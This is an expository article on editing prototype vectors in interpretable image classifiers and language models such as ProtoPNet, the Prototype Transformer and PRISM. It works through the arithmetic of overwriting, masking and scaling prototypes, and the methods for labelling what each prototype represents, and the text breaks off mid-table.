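# Editing prototype vectors in neural networks to understand and steer them

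## What a prototype vector is and what editing one means

A prototype vector is a list of numbers that a neural network learns during training and then uses as a fixed reference. The network measures how closely its internal description of each new input matches the list, and the strength of the match affects the output. Researchers have built image classifiers this way since the late 2010s and language models that write general text since 2026. Each prototype is stored separately, so a researcher can edit one without changing any other number in the network. People edit prototypes to find out what they contribute or to change what the network does.

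*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that can name bird species from photographs. It divides its description of a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, compares every patch with every prototype vector, and adds up the matches as evidence for each species. If one prototype comes from the red throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird, someone could overwrite it with the numbers for a white throat. If the network then fails to recognise the males but still recognises the females, the old vector probably represented the red throat. If the vector instead represented the red plastic of a garden feeder, a common object in hummingbird photographs, overwriting it might correct a mistake without retraining.

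In a real network, a prototype vector may represent several features at once. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ProtoPNet with a variant that illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet matched a patch with a red throat. The variant's patches shared a grey head, the transition from head to body, red or grey on the throat and white on the breast. The two networks learned their prototypes separately, so this does not prove that ProtoPNet's own vector represents the head. But "red throat" was a guess from a single picture, and editing the vector on that basis may also change how the network treats heads.

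### The quantities an edit changes

A neural network transforms its input in stages, called layers, and the numbers it holds at a given layer are its internal representation of that input. These numbers are also called activations, latent features or, in language models, the hidden state. ProtoPNet represents each patch by 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype has the same number of entries, so it can be compared with a patch.

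Networks measure similarity in three ways. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, a·b = Σ aᵢbᵢ, so it grows when the vectors point the same way and when their numbers are large. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on direction and ranges from −1 to 1. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, and a network that uses it converts small distances into high scores.

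The effect of editing a prototype depends on how the network measures similarity. Doubling every entry doubles the prototype's dot product with any patch, leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, and generally changes the Euclidean distance between them. The magnitude of the image features can matter too. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that it always dictated the similarity under Euclidean distance, and that cosine distance removed this influence.

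ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity score by a weight and sums the products into one number per species, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Two species with logits of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. An edit that lowers the higher logit by 2 brings both to 50%. If the higher logit had started 10 above the other, the same edit would have lowered its probability by only about 0.03 percentage points. A small change in probability is therefore weak evidence that a prototype has little effect on the logit.

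Language models produce a logit for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how badly they predict a text. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity depends on an average over the whole text, a large change at a few positions may barely affect it. If an edit halves the probability of the right token at only one position in a thousand, perplexity rises by only 0.07%.

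### What counts as a prototype vector

From here on, a prototype vector is a vector of parameters that the network learns in training and compares with its internal representation of each input. The resulting score, called the prototype activation, affects the output. Under this definition, a prototype need not resemble a real example, although much of the literature requires it to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, note that the word has several meanings and use it only for vectors very close or identical to a training example. Chen and colleagues force each prototype to be identical to a training patch.

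The two language models of 2026 tie their prototypes to training data more loosely. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, whose training pulls each prototype towards real tokens in context without making it equal to any of them. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes its prototypes simply as trainable parameter vectors. A prototype that equals a training patch can be shown as that image patch, but someone has to work out the meaning of any other prototype from the inputs that activate it.

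The closest relative of a prototype vector is a single neuron, which also takes a dot product, between its inputs and its incoming weights. A literal reading of the definition would therefore include every neuron in every network. But a neuron's output is one coordinate of the internal representation, while a prototype is a whole vector in that space, and the network has a separate step that scores the representation against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes work from 1986 on how a network can distribute a concept across many units. When a concept is distributed this way, editing one neuron changes only part of it. Designers of prototype networks hope to capture the whole concept in one vector, though the architecture alone does not guarantee that.

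Class averages are also called prototypes. In a well-known method for learning from a handful of examples, which Li and colleagues contrast with their own, the network averages the representations of each class's examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. These averages are computed from the examples rather than learned as separate parameters, and each class has only one, whereas ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species.

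Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden state while the model runs. They usually obtain the vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Unlike a prototype, a steering vector is not something the model compares with anything, and it is not part of the original model, so removing it restores that model.

Sparse autoencoder features are the easiest to confuse with prototype vectors, because both are banks of vectors of which a few are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of directions, called features. It describes a finished model, which runs just as well without it. Ley and colleagues add that these directions can lie far from any activation the model produces, which makes them hard to tie to training text. They also concede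 that without the two training terms that pull prototypes and tokens together, PRISM would learn a sparse dictionary too, though one built into the model.

### Four operations under one name

"Editing" covers at least four different interventions, and they would do different things to the red-throat prototype.

Overwriting a prototype replaces its stored numbers. The new vector responds to different patches, so the effect varies with the input. Some hummingbird photographs lose evidence for their species, and any photograph with a patch close to the new vector gains evidence for that species. ProtoPNet's own training includes such a step, called projection, which replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest training patch from the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection cannot change the prediction for a correctly classified image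 if the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. The main condition is that the prototypes move only a little, so the proof does not cover an edit that swaps a red throat for a white one.

Masking sets a prototype's contribution to zero during the computation and leaves the vector unchanged. Overwriting the vector with zeros is not equivalent. In a network that measures distance, some patches may lie close to the zero vector. In one that applies a softmax to dot products, a score of zero still produces a positive weight, since e⁰ is 1. Ma and colleagues masked prototypes on a larger scale. In their variant, each prototype has a radius, and they masked those with no training patch inside it. At one radius, about 188 of 202 prototypes remained and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. At a smaller one, about 61 remained and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5%. They refitted the output weights after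 masking, so these figures reflect both changes, and masking alone may have reduced accuracy more.

Scaling multiplies a prototype's contribution by a factor below one to suppress it or above one to boost it. Masking is scaling by zero. Ley and colleagues designed PRISM so that a user can scale or mask each prototype's contribution to the logits while the rest of the sum stays constant.

Changing the output weights alters how much a match counts towards each output, without changing the vector or its similarity scores. A ProtoPNet prototype begins with a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards each of the other 199, and a final round of training pushes most of the negative weights close to zero. In ProtoPNet, an editor could cancel a prototype's effect on one species and keep it for another, which masking cannot do. PRISM has no equivalent, because all its prototypes act on the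 vocabulary through one shared output matrix, and changing that matrix affects every prediction.

Published accounts do not always distinguish overwriting a prototype from masking it. Yordanov and colleagues describe their test of a prototype for the concept "female" both as randomly re-initialising it, which is overwriting, and as masking the gates through which it handles information. Results from one operation need not hold for the other, because a prototype filled with random numbers still passes something on, while a masked one passes on nothing.

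### From codebooks to language models

Prototypes are older than deep learning. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) traces them to the late 1980s, when Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization. The method keeps a set of labelled vectors and gives each input the label of the nearest one. In a popular variant, when an example x lies near the border between two classes, the method moves the closest prototype of the right class a small step towards x, w⁺ ← w⁺ + ε(x − w⁺), where the step size ε is between 0 and 1. It moves the closest prototype of the wrong class away by the same rule with a minus sign. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) describes an unsupervised counterpart that treats prototypes as the centres of clusters.

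Even then, the term "prototype" was imprecise. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) points out that the vectors Kohonen's method learns may not be the most typical members of their class, because several prototypes in one cluster spread out to cover it.

Kohonen's prototypes were usually in the same space as the raw input. In 2018, Li and colleagues instead compared inputs with prototypes in a representation that the network learns. Their classifier of handwritten digits compresses 784 pixels into 40 numbers, measures the distance to 15 prototypes, and can decode each prototype back into a picture. It reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.24% for a similar network without the prototype layer. One of its prototypes looked like a 2 but also had strong weights for 7 and 8, so overwriting it to correct how the network classifies 2s would also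 have affected 7s and 8s.

ProtoPNet, presented at a conference in 2019, used prototypes for parts of an image instead of the whole. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) applied the idea to sequences such as text, in a system named ProSeNet. Its developers updated the prototypes using feedback from a user study and reported that this made explanations clearer without reducing performance. This was an early case of people adjusting prototypes by hand, though the aim was to make them easier to understand, not to change a particular behaviour.

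The 2026 language models put prototypes in different places. The Prototype Transformer has 32 in every layer, where they replace self-attention, the step that moves information between tokens in an ordinary transformer. PRISM keeps the ordinary layers and adds its prototypes at the end, where the model converts the hidden state into scores for the next token. In its larger configuration, the Prototype Transformer performed worse than a conventional transformer with matched settings, with a perplexity of 29.5 against 25.8. PRISM models of up to 1.6 billion parameters either beat comparable dense models on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

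### Two hopes

One reason to accept that drawback is the hope that editing a prototype will show what it does. A list of the inputs that activate a prototype most strongly shows only what it correlates with, so finding out what depends on it requires changing the prototype and watching the output. Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful because the network really uses the comparisons when it classifies. Their argument holds for the arithmetic but doesn't cover the name a person gives to a prototype, as the hummingbird case shows. Testing the name requires predicting which outputs should change and which should not, then making the same edit to a prototype that ought not to matter. Yordanov and colleagues included such a control by editing a gender-neutral prototype from the same layer as their "female" one.

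The other hope is that an edit changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Retraining shifts many parameters at once, so it is hard to tell what else has changed. Yordanov and colleagues claim that their edits worsen perplexity only negligibly, and Ley and colleagues claim that suppressing chosen prototypes removes behaviours without further training or measurable loss in text quality. Both claims depend on each edited prototype having roughly one function, and Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prototypes are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns.

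An edit can also help us understand a network without steering it well, or steer it without helping us understand it. Editing a polysemantic prototype may fix a problem poorly, but we can still learn a good deal about the network because the side effects show what else the prototype does. Suppressing a prototype may stop an unwanted phrase even when the editor is wrong about what the prototype represents.

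## How a prototype vector affects the output

Overwriting one prototype can change much more in some networks than in others. In ProtoPNet, it changes a single similarity score. In the Prototype Transformer, it also changes how much every other prototype in the same layer contributes. In PRISM, simply rerunning the model with the new vector leaves the output unchanged. These effects follow from each network's equations relating prototypes to output, so an editor can work them out before running an experiment.

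### ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet first passes a photograph through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, and obtains 49 patch vectors. It then measures the Euclidean distance d between a prototype and each patch and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch equals the prototype. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.001 gives a score of 6.8, 0.01 gives 4.6, 0.1 gives 2.4 and 1 gives 0.7. The score therefore changes quickly near a patch and slowly far away. Moving a prototype from a squared distance of 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the score by 2.2, while moving it from 1 to 10 lowers it by only 0.6.

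Each prototype now has 49 scores, and ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the scores for all 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species, with no constant added.

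If overwriting a prototype changes its highest score from a to a′, the logit of each species changes by w(a′ − a), where w is the weight from that prototype to that species. The other 1,999 scores stay the same. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a toy example with penguins. A "royal beak" prototype scores 8 and has a weight of 10 towards the royal penguin, so it contributes 80 points. An "emperor yellow neck patch" prototype scores 3 and contributes 30 points to the emperor penguin. An edit that reduced the beak score to 2 would lower the royal penguin's total by 60 points and leave the emperor penguin's 30 points unchanged.

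Negative weights between a prototype and other classes increase the effect of editing the prototype. Chen and colleagues describe a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker in which the head prototype scores 6.499. Suppose an edit lowers this score to 1.5. With a weight of 1 towards its own species and 0 towards the others, the woodpecker's lead over every other species shrinks by about 5. With the initial weights of −0.5 towards the others, their logits also rise by about 2.5 each, so the lead shrinks by about 7.5. Training later shrinks most of these negative weights, so an editor needs to check the final weights in the trained model.

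The result of an overwrite is harder to predict because the network keeps only the highest score. It compares the new vector with all 49 patches, and the best match may now lie on a different part of the bird or on the background. The score also never reaches zero, because the fraction inside the logarithm is always greater than one. Patch vectors contain only numbers between 0 and 1. If the new vector does too and has 128 entries, the squared distance cannot exceed 128 and the score cannot fall below about 0.008. Overwriting a prototype with a distant vector can therefore have almost the same effect as masking it, but never exactly the same.

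Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection gives an upper limit on the effect of small changes. Under its conditions, moving every prototype at once lowers the correct species' logit by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how far they may move. This limit is between 0.69 and 0.81 per prototype for any δ. To guarantee that the prediction stays the same, the theorem requires the correct species' logit to lead the runner-up's by twice the total limit, which is at least 13.9 for ten prototypes per species. At that lead, the runner-up has less than a millionth of the winner's probability. Projection may well be harmless for many images with smaller leads, but the theorem does not cover them.

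ProtoPNet bases its prediction solely on comparisons between the image and its prototypes, according to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such classifiers. Editing one prototype can still change how much the network relies on the others if someone refits the last layer afterwards. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues removed one prototype from a ProtoPNet by forcing its output weights to zero and chose new weights for the rest. The weight of another, fairly different prototype roughly doubled. The edited network was then relying on different evidence, and comparing it with the original would have mixed the effect of the removal with the effect of the new weights.

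Related classifiers can behave differently even without refitting. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) notes that prototype networks compute their activations in several ways. This matters a great deal in *ProtoSolo* (2025), where the network passes on only the highest-scoring prototype of each class. If a class's two best prototypes score 6.5 and 4.4, overwriting the second has no effect unless its new score exceeds 6.5. Lowering the first to 1.5 reduces the score passed on by 2.1 points instead of 5, because the second prototype is now the highest. Someone who saw no change after editing the second prototype could easily conclude that it represented nothing useful, when the network just did not use its score for that image.

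### Prototype Transformer

Apart from its prototypes, the Prototype Transformer has the same overall design as LLaMA-3, an open language model from Meta. The larger version has 12 layers and 384 prototypes in all. Each prototype controls a channel, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yordanov and colleagues define the calculation in three steps.

The first step is the write gate. For each earlier token, the layer takes the dot product of the token's hidden state with each of the 32 prototypes, divides the results by a learned constant called the temperature, and applies a softmax. This gives each prototype a share of the token, and the shares add up to one. A token that matches one prototype strongly goes mostly into that prototype's channel.

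In the second step, each channel averages what it has received. The layer turns every earlier token into a value vector v, which holds the content to be passed on, and computes

m = Σ βⁿ s v / Σ βⁿ s

The sums run over all earlier tokens but exclude the current one. Here, s is a token's share in this channel, and n is how many positions back it is. Each prototype has its own learned decay β, between 0 and 1, which makes older tokens count for less. Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average.

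The third step is the read gate. The layer transforms the current token's hidden state with a learned matrix, compares the result with the same 32 prototypes, and applies another softmax to get each channel's share. It then sums the channels' averages, weighted by these shares. Finally, the layer applies another learned matrix to the sum, multiplies it by a single learned number, α, and adds the result to the token's hidden state.

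Yordanov and colleagues convert each decay β into a half-life, −ln 2 / ln β, the number of positions over which a token's weight halves. A β of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 tokens. Two prototypes in the same layer of their model had half-lives of 5.04 and 12.26 tokens. A prototype in a later layer had a half-life of 0.14 tokens, so a token two positions back counted for less than 1% as much as an equally well-matched token one position back.

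The half-life describes a token's weight relative to newer tokens, because the average divides by the total weight. With a β of 0.9, a token ten positions back with a share of 0.665 still has about three times the weight of a previous token whose share is 0.090. If nothing newer matches the prototype, an old token can dominate the channel for a long time. β is stored separately from the vector, so replacing a punctuation prototype with a topic prototype keeps the old half-life, which may be much too short for a topic.

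Because of the softmax, editing one prototype also changes the other prototypes' shares. In a layer with three prototypes, a token might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by the temperature. Raising e to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing these by their total of 11.11 gives the shares in the first row below. If someone then overwrites the first prototype, its score for this token might fall to 0.

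| Token A | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Prototype 1 overwritten, score now 0 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Prototype 1 masked after the softmax | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The second and third prototypes have not changed, but their shares have each grown by a factor of 2.35. In general, if the edited prototype's share goes from s to s′, every other share is multiplied by (1 − s′)/(1 − s). The side effects are therefore largest on the tokens that the old prototype matched best. If the edited prototype's share on a token falls from 90% to 3%, every other share is multiplied by almost ten. With 32 prototypes, the average share is about 3%, and even a fall from there to zero would multiply the other shares by only 1.03.

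Dividing by the total weight does not undo this, because the edit changes different tokens' shares by different factors. Only a factor common to all tokens would cancel. For example, suppose a token B scores 0, 1 and 0 both before and after the edit, so its shares stay at 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. If we ignore the decay and let the value be 1 for token A and 0 for token B, the second channel's average is A's fraction of the total weight. Before the edit, this is 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.576), or 0.30. The edit raises A's share to 0.576, the same as B's, so the average rises to 0.50 even though the second prototype has not changed.

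The third channel's average also rises from 0.30 to 0.50, while the first channel's falls from 0.76 to 0.50. If the current token's read-gate scores are 2, 1 and 0 before the edit and 0, 1 and 0 afterwards, the combined result falls from 0.60 to 0.50. This drop reflects the change in the edited channel, the changes in the other two, and the change in how much the token reads from each, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to what the first prototype represented.

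Masking after the softmax avoids the redistribution, as the last row of the table shows. The first prototype's share becomes zero and the others stay the same, so the shares no longer add up to one. Yordanov and colleagues describe zeroing the output of either gate as equivalent to removing the whole channel. Their equations support this, since either mask should set the channel's term to zero and so give the same result. Yet in their tests the two masks moved the probability of the word "women" in opposite directions on the same sentence, so it is not yet clear what operation "masking" refers to in the Prototype Transformer. The code probably does something that the equations leave out. It may apply the mask before the softmax, or it may handle a channel with no input in an unexpected way, since the average for that channel is zero divided by zero.

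Changing a prototype in one layer also changes the hidden states that the next layer receives, and therefore the scores of unedited prototypes in later layers. But much information bypasses the edited layer's prototypes. A skip connection adds each token's existing hidden state to what the channels supply. Because the channels contain only earlier tokens, this connection is the only way a token's own content gets past this step. A separate feed-forward network in each layer then processes the sum.

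The number α scales how much a layer's channels contribute to the hidden state. In a smaller model, Yordanov and colleagues found that α in the first layer ended at 0.67 with their full design and at 0.26 without three features they added to stabilise it. With α at 0.26, any change in the channels' combined output reaches the hidden state at about a quarter of its size. A weak effect in such a layer would be due more to the layer's low α than to the prototype.

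Another experiment by Yordanov and colleagues bears on how much the gates matter overall. They took 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning but small differences in wording, such as a typo or a synonym. They then replaced one sentence's prototype shares with the other's and checked whether the two next-token predictions moved closer together. The predictions did so for more than half of the pairs in five of seven categories, but the average distance between them usually changed little. It fell from 0.113 to 0.109 for synonyms and from 0.398 to 0.322 for punctuation, which had the largest change. So most of the difference between the predictions did not depend on the shares. That difference may have partly bypassed the channels and partly passed through them, because the experiment fixed how much each token contributed but did not change the value vectors.

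### PRISM

Ley and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between PRISM's final hidden state, z, and every prototype, replace negative values with zero, and keep the k highest as the activations, a. In the stronger of their large models, each prediction uses at most 32 of 16,384 prototypes.

The model multiplies each active prototype p by its activation and adds the results, which gives an approximation of the hidden state, ẑ = Σ a p. Whatever the approximation misses is the residual, r = z − ẑ. The output matrix W then turns the hidden state into logits:

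logits = Wz = Wr + Σ a Wp

The right-hand side shows how much each prototype contributes to each token. Wp is the prototype's vocabulary signature, a list with one score per token. The activation determines how much weight the signature has at this position.

This equation has a consequence for editing that Ley and colleagues do not spell out. The following derivation uses only their published equations. Suppose someone overwrites a prototype and runs the model again. The hidden state z is the same as before, because the transformer computes it before any prototype comes into play. The approximation changes to some new vector ẑ′, and the residual becomes r′ = z − ẑ′. The logits are then

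Wr′ + Wẑ′ = W(z − ẑ′) + Wẑ′ = Wz

Replacing a prototype vector leaves the output exactly the same because the residual cancels the edit. This holds for any replacement, including random numbers, and would hold if someone overwrote all 16,384 prototypes at once.

To change the output, the editor has to keep the old residual, which gives W(r + ẑ′). For example, suppose z is (3, 4) and there are two prototypes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), both allowed to be active. Their cosine similarities with z are 0.6 and 0.8, so they contribute (2.4, 0) and (0, 3.2), and the residual is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the vocabulary has two tokens, whose logits are the two coordinates. If the editor then overwrites the first prototype with (0, 2), its similarity with z becomes 0.8 and its contribution becomes (0, 1.6).

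| | Sum of prototype contributions | Residual | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 and 4.0 |
| Overwritten, residual recomputed | (0, 4.8) | (3.0, −0.8) | 3.0 and 4.0 |
| Overwritten, old residual kept | (0, 4.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 and 5.6 |

With the residual recomputed, the second token keeps its probability of 73%. With the old residual, its probability rises to 99.3%.

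If someone overwrites a prototype in a saved copy of PRISM and shares the file, anyone who runs it according to these equations gets the original model's predictions. For the edit to change the predictions, the program must also keep the old prototypes, use them to compute the old residual, and add the new contributions to that residual. Masking a prototype also leaves the predictions unchanged if the program recomputes the residual after removing the prototype.

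Ley and colleagues avoid the problem in their interventions by holding the residual constant. Their steering formula multiplies the prototype's activation by its vocabulary signature and a chosen strength, then adds this correction to the original logits. If the prototype is active, a strength of −1 cancels its contribution, which is equivalent to masking it while keeping the old residual. A strength of +1 doubles the contribution, and a strength below −1 pushes the logits of the tokens it favoured below what they would be without the prototype. The formula as written uses activations from before the model selects the top k, so it could subtract a contribution that an unselected prototype never made to the original prediction.

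The cancellation also affects what the prototypes learn. Unless the training code treats the residual as fixed, they learn nothing from errors in predicting the next token, because the logits equal Wz whatever the prototypes are. They learn only from the other parts of the training objective, one of which penalises a large residual and two of which pull prototypes and hidden states towards each other. These parts also change the transformer itself, so the prototypes can shape the model during training even though overwriting one later has no effect.

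PRISM doesn't fit the definition of a prototype vector well, because the definition requires the activation to affect the output. In an ordinary run the activation has no effect, since the prototypes divide the hidden state into readable pieces that add up to the same total however the model divides it. The prototypes affect the output only when someone changes one piece and keeps the others fixed.

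Ley and colleagues have evidence that the prototype contributions carry most of the prediction. In a small model trained on simple stories, they removed either the residual or the prototype contributions and measured how much worse the model predicted. When the results are converted to perplexity, removing the residual raised it from 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototype contributions raised it to about 11,000. An edit that keeps the old residual can therefore still act on most of what the prediction depends on. But the effect was almost as large when they trained without the two terms that pull prototypes and hidden states together. The result shows that a few vectors can reconstruct most of the hidden state, as any good sparse dictionary would, but not that the transformer used those vectors to reach its prediction.

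The residual's contribution to the output depends on how many prototypes are active and how the model is trained. When Ley and colleagues allowed 64 active prototypes in the small model, removing the residual lowered the average log probability only about a fifth as much as it did with 8. When they attached prototypes to a finished model and trained only its final parts further, the prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% when they trained everything together. The same edit could therefore have a much smaller effect in a model that had prototypes added after training.

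Even with the residual held fixed, prototypes in PRISM are not fully independent, because only the top k are active at each position. An edit that moves a prototype into the top k pushes out the weakest member, and an edit that moves one out lets another in. If the membership stays the same, the other activations do not change. This is less disruptive than the Prototype Transformer's softmax, where every share changes, but a swap at one position could still surprise someone who looks only at the prototype they edited.

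### What to establish before an edit

Editing a prototype vector affects every part of the calculation that uses it, so an editor should find those parts first. In ProtoPNet, the vector determines only what the prototype responds to, and the last layer determines how that response affects the output. In the Prototype Transformer, the same vector controls both writing to a channel and reading from it, while the channel's content comes from the tokens. In PRISM, the vector determines both when the prototype responds and which tokens it favours, so overwriting it cannot change one without changing the other. Doubling every number in a PRISM prototype leaves its activation unchanged but doubles its contribution to the logits if the residual stays fixed.

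Next, the editor should check whether prototypes compete through a softmax, a limit on how many can be active, or a rule that keeps only the best in each class. If they do, the editor needs to record the activations of all the prototypes in that layer, not just the edited one, on the same inputs before and after the edit. In the Prototype Transformer, the editor should also record the channel averages, since they can shift even at positions where the current token is unrelated to the edited prototype.

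A final check is whether information can bypass the prototypes. A crude test is to overwrite all the prototypes in one layer with random numbers and compare the logits before and after. In ProtoPNet this should destroy the classifier, because the image affects the output only through the prototypes. In the Prototype Transformer the test roughly measures how much the rest of the model depends on that layer's routing. In PRISM with a recomputed residual, the logits should change only by rounding error. If so, a failed edit is not evidence about any particular prototype.

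## Finding out what a prototype stands for

Before editing a prototype vector, a researcher needs a guess about what it represents. Researchers usually look first at the training example closest to the vector, then at the inputs that activate it most. Some prototypes also have a vocabulary signature or a decay rate to examine. Finally, a person or a language model writes a label based on this evidence. Any gap in the evidence carries over into the label, and a wrong label can lead to an edit that tests the wrong thing.

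### The nearest training examples

In ProtoPNet, projection ties each prototype to a training patch, but the editor still has to guess which feature of the patch matters.

PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that a hidden state usually stands for many possible next tokens, while the training text supplies only one, so they treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster instead of tying it to a single token. Two clustering terms in the training objective pull prototypes and hidden states together. To check the result, they find each prototype's highest activation over a long stretch of validation text and average these values over all prototypes to get the coverage. Activations in PRISM are cosine similarities, so a coverage of 1 would mean that every prototype points in the same direction as the hidden state of some token in that text.

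Ley and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on simple stories, using four different strengths of clustering. In the table, cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The last column is the weighted average rank of the correct next token in the active prototypes' vocabulary signatures.

| Clustering | Coverage | Cross-entropy | Rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 1.2435 | 61.6 |
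| Mild | 0.942 | 1.2448 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 0.987 | 1.2513 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 0.997 | 1.2734 | 11.7 |

Standard clustering raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.987 and increased perplexity by only 0.8%. The coverage values are cosines, corresponding to angles of about 80 and 9 degrees. Part of the difference may come from prototypes that never entered the top k, since their activation counts as zero. Mild clustering achieved most of the improvement in coverage and increased perplexity by just 0.1%.

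Coverage depends only on each prototype's best match, so a prototype could lie very close to one token's hidden state and still be active on many unrelated tokens. The last column is better evidence that clustering makes prototypes more specific. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with standard clustering.

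The nearest training example is currently a much weaker guide to a prototype added to a finished model than to one trained with the model from the start. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a model trained on the same stories, their best version reached a coverage of 0.473, compared with 0.987 for PRISM trained from scratch, although the two predicted text about equally well. They trained only the model's final parts, so its hidden states could hardly move towards the prototypes. Training more of the model might narrow the gap.

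### The inputs that activate it most

In PRISM, the training examples nearest a prototype also activate it most, because activation measures similarity. In the Prototype Transformer, the editor has to run the model and record the gates. Yordanov and colleagues summed each prototype's write-gate shares over each sequence of validation text, ranked the sequences by their totals and looked at the top ten. Within each sequence, they picked out the tokens with the highest shares.

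Ten sequences are a tiny sample, about 0.06% of the total if each of the 18,015 validation documents supplied one, and they all come from the same extreme. Suppose a prototype takes a 90% share of any token that belongs to a date and a 3% share of every other token, which is about average. Its top ten would probably contain only dates. But in a 100-token passage with a single date token, that token would supply only 0.9 of the channel's total weight of 3.87, or 23%, if we ignore the decay. The other 77% would come from kinds of token that are never highlighted in the top ten. An editor who overwrote this prototype to change how the model handles dates would also change what the channel carries for ordinary text.

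A simple precaution is to also sample inputs from the middle and bottom of the activation range. If they fit the same description as the strongest matches, that description probably covers most of what the prototype does. If they look unrelated, the description holds only for the strongest matches. PRISM needs less of this checking because at most 32 of its 16,384 prototypes are active at any position, so on average a prototype is active at no more than one position in 512.

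The ranking also depends on which gate the editor records. Yordanov and colleagues found that the read gate tended to peak one token before the write gate. In a passage on "fall protection systems", one prototype's read gate peaked at "fall" and its write gate at "protection". They suggest that the read gate selects the channel likely to matter for the next token, and the write gate then updates that channel. A list of the write gate's top tokens would show "protection", but the channel would have most influence at "fall", when the model is predicting "protection".

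### Vocabulary signature and decay rate

A vocabulary signature needs no input text. Its highest scores show which continuations a PRISM prototype favours. In an example from Ley and colleagues, the model has to continue a sentence about a broken object that someone can fix "with a little". One active prototype favoured "bit", another "help", "work" and "fix", a third "love", "care" and "kindness", and a fourth "help", "love" and "patience". Twelve more were active at the same position. Since support for "help" came mainly from two prototypes, masking only one of them might leave it a likely continuation.

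The top of the signature shows only part of a prototype's effect. The softmax depends on differences between logits, so adding the same number to every token's score doesn't change the output probabilities. A score of 2 means little if the average token scores 1.9. A prototype may also act mainly by lowering the logits of certain tokens, which a list of its five highest-scoring tokens would not include. Suppressing that prototype would make those tokens more likely, and an editor who had read only the top of the list would not expect this. The signature also doesn't show when the prototype is active, so it needs to be read alongside the inputs that activate it.

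Prototypes in the Prototype Transformer have no comparable signature, but each one has a decay rate. Yordanov and colleagues tested whether a short half-life goes with a narrow, word-level pattern. They measured narrowness with a repetition score, the proportion of repeats among the tokens that most activated each prototype. A prototype with a half-life of 5.04 tokens responded to phrases such as "in the" and "of the" and scored 0.73. Another in the same layer, with a half-life of 12.26 tokens, responded to expressions of change, such as "converted to", and scored 0.25.

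These two examples make the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all the prototypes tested, the rank correlation between half-life and repetition was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Average repetition was 0.41, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.27 in successive quarters of the prototypes, ordered from shortest half-life to longest. A half-life above about 13 tokens is therefore a weak hint that a prototype responds to something broader than particular words, and an editor can infer very little from a shorter one.

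### Labels and how to score them

Reading the top sequences for all 384 prototypes in the larger Prototype Transformer takes a long time, so Yordanov and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. For each prototype, GPT-5.1 received the ten top sequences and their most activating tokens, named the main theme and gave three scores. One score, disentanglement, rates from 1 to 10 how clearly the main theme stands out. The other two are the number of sequences, out of ten, that contain the theme and the number of unrelated themes.

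For comparison, GPT-5.1 also scored attention heads (which move information between tokens) and sparse autoencoder features from a conventional transformer trained on the same text. Random sets of ten sentences served as a null model. The table shows means and standard deviations.

| What GPT-5.1 scored | Disentanglement | Sequences with the theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
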